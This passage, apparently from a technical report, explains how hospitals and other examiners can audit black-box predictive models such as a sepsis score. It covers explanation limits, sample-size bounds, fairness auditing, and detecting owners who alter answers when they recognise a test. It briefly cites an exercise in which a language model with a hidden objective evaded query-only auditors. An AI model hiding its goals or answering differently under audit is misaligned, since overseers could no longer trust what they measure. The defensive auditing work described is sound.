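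The same scores are therefore compatible with any predictions for the other patients. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, however many there are, if their number is finite. Limiting the tree's depth limits its number of regions, which makes SHAP informative. Similar results hold for gradients and for explanations that give an arbitrary case with a different prediction. An explanation that gives the nearest such case is informative even for complex models, because every closer case must get the same prediction as the original. Perfectly correlated inputs can make SHAP uninformative even for simple models, because the scores depend partly on combinations of inputs that never occur.

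This means that conclusions from a SHAP chart depend on an assumption about how simple or smooth the model is, and a hospital with only outside access usually can't check that assumption. Some charts may still be useful, because a real vendor's model isn't infinitely complex.

### Influence that travels through other inputs

Attributions can also be right about an input and still mislead. Suppose a bank's policy forbids using an applicant's precise location to predict default, and the vendor retrains the model without it. SHAP then gives location a score of zero. But the model still uses commuting distance, which depends on where the applicant lives, so location can still affect the prediction.

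Mazhar and Galhotra (2026) designed *CAFÉ* to detect this kind of influence using queries. The examiner supplies a causal graph showing which inputs depend on the one in question, and some data from which to learn how they depend on it. CAFÉ changes the input, updates everything downstream, and measures

total influence = prediction with the new value and its consequences − prediction with the old value and its consequences.

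A direct probe changes the input and holds everything else fixed. For an applicant who moves from 5 to 40 kilometres from work, the direct influence of location might be zero while the total influence is 4 percentage points. CAFÉ can also update one chain of inputs at a time to find which chain carries the influence.

Mazhar and Galhotra tested CAFÉ on two standard simulated networks, one for car insurance and one for patient monitoring. For each network, they used four methods to try to remove an input's influence from 60 models, but every model kept some of it. In the 15 models retrained without the input, 84% of its influence survived on the insurance network and 93% on the patient network. SHAP, permutation importance and two other direct probes flagged none of these 15 on either network. CAFÉ flagged all 60 models on both, and raised no false alarms on 15 clean ones. It also ranked pairs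 of inputs correctly by influence 92% to 93% of the time, while no other check exceeded 71%.

The comparison favours CAFÉ, because the researchers defined influence to include indirect routes and gave CAFÉ the correct graph. A direct probe measures only direct influence, so its zero is correct for the removed column. When the graph included one false link to an input that the clean models used, CAFÉ raised false alarms on 93% and 80% of those models. Missing links are more dangerous, because CAFÉ can't test a route that isn't in the graph.

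On real census data, with only a rough causal order of the variables supplied by the examiner, CAFÉ estimated that 94% of the influence of sex on predicted income remained after sex was removed, mainly through a column that records whether someone is a husband or a wife. A bank could suspect that column without a full causal graph, but CAFÉ gives it an estimate to take to the vendor.

### Turning a suspicion into evidence

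Explanations can still suggest faults that nobody thought to look for. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was 94% accurate on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The researchers confirmed the problem with the data by checking the training set, where the word appeared in 22% of messages, 99% of them about atheism. An outsider without the training data could delete "Posting" from a few hundred new messages and count how many predictions changed.

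Adebayo and colleagues used much the same check to establish which of their models were faulty. They added the hospital tag to X-rays that the model had put in other age groups, and counted how many switched to the group that went with the tag. They called a model faulty if more than 85% switched and sound if fewer than 10% did. This is a better test than any of the explanations in the study. It needs only queries and an image editor, but somebody has to suspect the tag first.

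Queries can confirm how a model behaves, but checking whether that behavior is correct requires data on outcomes. Liu and Yang collected 601 unexpected relationships GPT-6 Astra had found in the clean stroke models, such as two symptoms that together raised the predicted risk more than expected. Only 11% held up in patients from a later period, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Most were probably noise the models had learned from their training data.

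Suppose a SHAP plot suggests that the sepsis score depends heavily on orders for blood cultures. The hospital can take the patient records behind 300 new alerts, delete the culture orders, and run the records through the model again. It should also delete any antibiotics that followed, so that the altered records describe patients who could exist. If 150 of the alerts disappear, the model relies on the orders. To find out whether the alerts also come too late, the hospital can use recorded outcomes, as Kamran and colleagues did, to measure performance on only the predictions made before a culture order.

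## Mathematical limits on what queries can show

If tests like these find no fault in the hospital's sepsis score, the staff's confidence in it should depend on how many cases they tried, how they chose them, and what they can safely assume about the model.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the model fails on a share p of the patients it meets in use, and staff can recognise a failure when they see one. If they pick n of these patients at random, each has a 1 − p chance of passing, so the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

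(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n.

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 300 clean cases, the hospital can rule out a failure rate above 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases. If one of 3,000 cases fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%.

For missed cases of sepsis, n counts only patients who had sepsis. The hospital sees 100 of these patients a year, so a year without a miss is still compatible with a miss rate of 3%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 30 years without a miss.

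The formula works only if the hospital's test cases are representative of the patients it sees in practice. Suppose 2% of patients are on dialysis and the model fails on all of them, but the test charts come from a ward that has no dialysis patients. The hospital could test 3,000 of these charts, find no failures, and conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1% when it is 2%. Invented charts have the same problem, because nobody knows how often such patients occur. The cases also have to be independent. If the 3,000 cases are hourly scores from only 30 patients, they provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent cases would. If a software update changes the model, the hospital has to start counting again from zero.

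### Estimating an average and proving an absence

Averages take relatively few queries to estimate. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, note that about 1/ε² random queries are enough to estimate, to within ε, the share of people who get a positive prediction. A 95% margin of error of 5 percentage points takes about 400 queries, and a margin of 1 point takes about 10,000. These numbers don't depend on the model's size or complexity.

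An examiner who only needs to know whether a difference exceeds some limit can often stop sooner. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested this on models that predict whether people earn over $50,000. The limit was a 5-point gap between men and women in the share of positive predictions. After each query, the procedure compared how well the answers so far fitted a gap above the limit and a gap within it, and stopped when one fitted clearly better. This took an average of 191 queries for a model with a 17-point gap and 2,349 for one with a 9-point gap.

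The second measure compares how the models treated only the men and women who actually earned over $50,000. For one model with a gap of 7.5 points, 80% of the audits used all 3,362 available people without reaching a verdict. Anyone who sets a limit should therefore decide in advance how to handle an inconclusive result. Seeing the model's raw scores instead of its decisions cut the 2,349 queries to 708, but gave no consistent benefit on the second measure. The raw-score version also tests a slightly different question, whether the average scores differ.

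Proving that a failure never happens is much harder. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that it would require trying every possible input. Whatever smaller set of inputs the examiner tries, some other model would give the same answers on all of them and fail on an input that nobody tried. Estimating accuracy without outcomes is impossible for a similar reason.

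Testing every possible input may be feasible for a very small model. A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible combinations, which a program making 1,000 queries a second could test in under 20 minutes. With 40 such inputs, the same program would take about 35 years.

Otherwise the examiner must assume something about the untested inputs, such as that the score changes smoothly. Suppose the vendor guarantees that the predicted risk never changes by more than 5 percentage points per unit of lactate. If staff query one chart with lactate at every 0.4 units from 0 to 20, any other value in that range is within 0.2 units of a tested one, so their scores can differ by at most 1 percentage point. This takes 51 queries, but covering every combination of ten inputs at 51 values each would take about 10¹⁷. The guarantee may also be false, since tree models can contain glitches,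 the sudden reversals that Chandra and colleagues found.

Another option is to assume a type of model. If the score is a plain logistic regression with d inputs, then

log-odds = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

has d + 1 unknown numbers, and d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to calculate them all, provided that the software returns exact scores. The examiner then has the whole formula and can check any claim about it. Queries can refute assumptions like these but can't confirm them, so the support has to come from somewhere else, such as the vendor's documentation.

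### Choosing each query in the light of earlier answers

Knowing the type of model also lets the examiner choose queries more cleverly. In the kind of audit that Yan and Zhang introduced, the examiner keeps track of every model of the known type that agrees with the answers so far. For whatever property the audit is measuring, such as the share of patients who trigger an alert, this set of models has a diameter:

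diameter = highest value among the consistent models − lowest value among them.

When the diameter has shrunk to 2ε, the midpoint is within ε of the truth.

Suppose staff know that an alert depends only on whether lactate is above some fixed level, and they want to know what share of patients would trigger one. Before any queries, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. They sort the patients by lactate and submit the middle patient's record to the model. If it triggers an alert, everyone with higher lactate would trigger one too, so the share is between 50% and 100%. Each further query in the middle of the remaining range halves that range. After six queries, the range is about 1.6 percentage points wide, so its midpoint is within 1 point of the true share. Random sampling would need about 10,000 queries for the same margin.

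For models with more inputs, Yan and Zhang describe a strategy that chooses each query to minimize the number of further queries needed in the worst case. No deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer queries, but finding the best query is infeasible for realistic models, so they also offer a faster approximation. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) narrows the task to learning how the model treats members of different groups relative to one another. The number of queries then depends on how complicated these comparisons can be. Many different models remain compatible with the answers, which may reassure a vendor worried about customers copying its product. The method still requires knowing the type of model.

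The diameter also measures how far a result could change if the vendor later replaced the model with one that gives the same answers to the audit's queries. Suppose a group has 2,000 patients, and staff query a random 1,000 of them and get 300 alerts. Their estimate of 30% is probably accurate. But if the model is flexible enough, a new version could repeat those 1,000 answers and flag anywhere from none to all of the other patients, so the share flagged in the whole group could be anywhere from 15% to 65%.

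Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues proved when clever queries can't reduce this uncertainty. If the type of model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, the answer for one patient reveals nothing about any other. For the difference in alert rates between two groups, which can range from −1 to 1, they show that

diameter = 2 − (share of group 1 queried + share of group 2 queried).

Only the number of patients queried in each group matters, so no strategy for choosing them can do better than random sampling. For example, querying 10% of each group always leaves a diameter of 1.8 out of a possible 2. No strategy can do better than random sampling if the examiner doesn't know the type of model either, since any set of answers is then possible.

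They also measured the diameter for real types of model on three datasets, querying a tenth of each. The most flexible models had a diameter of almost 2 on two of the datasets. Linear models had a very small diameter on the two larger datasets. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model combines many decision trees, so a hospital would probably gain little from querying it adaptively. Random sampling can still estimate averages for a model that hasn't changed, because the theorem concerns a guarantee that covers every consistent model, including ones that no vendor would sell.

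### When the owner knows about the test

All these calculations assume that the model answers test queries as it would answer queries about real patients, but an owner who recognises the test may change the answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, and deleted the advertisements those searches would find. The changes may be too few for an examiner to notice. In an audit of 400 people in two equal groups, two changed answers are enough to reduce the measured gap by a percentage point.

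One defence against altered answers is for the examiner to know some of the right answers already. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study an examiner who submits cases from a private labelled set and counts how often the model's answers disagree with the labels. If the model makes many more errors than good models usually make on the same task, the owner may have altered the answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this method fails if the owner knows what the examiner expects, because the owner can then find answers that look both fair and honest. A hospital would therefore do better to use its own charts than a public dataset.

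Private data don't always solve the problem. In experiments with up to 5,000 test cases, an owner's ability to hide a gap between groups shrank to almost nothing for recognising smiles in photographs. In the three other settings, which included predicting whether people had a job, the owner could still hide part of the gap. Even unaltered models make many errors on such tasks, so altered answers can pass for ordinary mistakes. Good models also often make errors when predicting sepsis.

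A hospital with a log of past scores can use a stronger check, because it knows how the model itself answered during ordinary care. It can mix some of these old charts into the test and see whether the scores match. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues give a formula for how well such check cases work:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q m/n)ᵏ,

where n is the number of cases in the test, m is the number of altered answers, k is the number of check cases, and q is the chance that the owner can't tell a check case from the rest. Each check case has a q m/n chance of exposing an alteration, and the owner escapes only if all k of them miss.

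Suppose the owner alters 50 answers out of 1,000 and can't recognise any of the check cases, so q is 1. With 60 check cases, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This matches the 3/n rule, since 3/60 is 5%. If the owner recognises half of the check cases, the chance falls to 78%. If the owner recognises none but alters only five answers, it falls to 26%, and the hospital would need about 600 check cases to get back to 95%. A mismatch doesn't prove deceit, because the vendor may have updated the model or the data feed may have changed. Whatever the cause, the test results no longer describe the model that produced the old scores.

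The 2026 study also proposes a protocol that hides which cases the examiner will use:

1. The owner and the examiner agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic code, so that it can't change them later.
3. The examiner retrieves the answers for a random subset using private information retrieval, a technique that prevents the owner from seeing which records the examiner reads.

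An owner who wants to influence the result must now alter answers throughout the candidate set. Detection rates were calculated for seven combinations of dataset and protected group, with twice as many candidates as audit cases and 50 check cases. The chance of detection rose from 68% to 90% in the best case and from 1.5% to 2.8% in the worst. In the worst case, the smaller group made up 8% of the data and the gap was tiny, so the owner needed to alter few answers to influence the result.

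These gains may be overestimated. Detection depends on the share of answers altered, and a larger candidate set doesn't raise that share by itself. The share rose in the calculations because they assume a cautious owner would remove the whole gap to be reasonably sure of passing, instead of the half the limit required. An owner willing to take more risk would alter fewer answers. The protocol still prevents an owner from tailoring its answers to the exact test set, and retrieving an answer took a few seconds at most.

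### The argument over access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that examiners should have more than queries, and they raise five objections to relying on outside access. There are too many possible inputs, so examiners have to guess which to try. They can't study the parts of a system separately. Their results depend on the inputs they choose, and a model can pass a statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning is biased. Explanations produced from outside are often unreliable, as tests with planted faults also showed. Finally, queries give little guidance on how to repair a fault. With access to the model's parameters, an examiner can search for failures much more efficiently, study the model's internal computations, and retrain a copy to see whether harmful abilities emerge.

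mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a reply by a practising auditor, rejects all five objections. The auditor uses all the historical data available, which show how a system treated real people, so there is no need to guess at inputs. In the auditor's view, an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and finding the reason is a job for whoever fixes it.

This argument is convincing for harms that have already affected many people. But historical data can't reveal a failure in conditions that haven't occurred, and the 3/n limit also applies to historical data. The division of labour also suits a regulator better than a hospital, which needs to know the cause of a failure to decide whether to repair a data feed or stop using the score.

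Examiners can answer many of the objections with data and documentation, without access to the parameters. A description of how Epic identified sepsis cases would have shown hospitals that the first version had learned from billing codes. A list of inputs that included antibiotic orders would have given them reason to test the alerts without those orders. A diagram of the system would show whether a separate filter changes the scores, and a summary of the training data would show which patients were missing. Casper and colleagues themselves argue that such material helps examiners design better tests and trace faults to their source.

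Documents can't replace queries, however. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the training data and procedure often don't determine how a model behaves, because of underspecification. They conclude that query access is the minimum for a meaningful audit, and that whether an auditor needs more access depends on the question. They also say that query results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if the owner doesn't treat test queries differently.

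An audit's reliability also depends on the quality of the data. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of models that predict reoffending and healthcare coverage, and found that removing or anonymising parts of individual records could make even simple comparisons between groups unreliable. Heavily anonymised records from a vendor may therefore be less useful for an audit than they appear.

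In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much different kinds of access help an audit. They trained neural networks to audit other models, and varied the number of queries, the size of the auditing network and how much of the audited model it could access. More queries and computing power helped more than access to the internals when the task was to estimate gaps between groups in 1,650 small classifiers. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting whether a model's owner had returned the answer to a different query. The auditing networks learned from many models whose true gaps or altered answers were known, and a hospital wouldn't have such examples. The results still suggest that a hospital that trusts its vendor should ask for more data before it asks for parameters.

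The objections apply with different force to a sepsis score and to a large general model, such as one that writes text:

| Objection to outside access | Small predictive model | Large general model |
|---|---|---|
| Too many inputs to try | Partly: past charts cover common cases but not rare combinations | Strongly: users can type anything |
| Parts can't be studied separately | Weakly: documentation can usually describe the few parts | Strongly: filters and other components can hide what the model does |
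| Results depend on the inputs chosen | Weakly for averages over a random sample, strongly for rare failures | Strongly: there is seldom one agreed population to sample from |
| Explanations are unreliable | Strongly | Strongly, including the model's own account of its reasons |
| Little help with repairs | Weakly: the hospital can't retrain the model anyway | Strongly for a developer who can |
| Retraining may bring out harmful abilities | Hardly at all: the model only returns a risk | Strongly |

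Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise with a language model that had a hidden objective. A team with the model's parameters and training data discovered the objective, but a team limited to queries did not. A model that only returns a risk of sepsis has much less scope for a hidden objective.

Access to a model's parameters can make proof possible, especially for small models. In a plain logistic regression, the sign of the weight on lactate determines whether the predicted risk can ever fall as lactate rises. For a small set of decision trees, a program can sometimes check a rule like this for every possible input. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that analysing large networks this thoroughly is still an open problem. To protect trade secrets, they suggest that examiners work at the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements, or run their tests through software that doesn't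 release the parameters. A sepsis vendor could let an independent examiner check its formula this way and give the hospital only the results.
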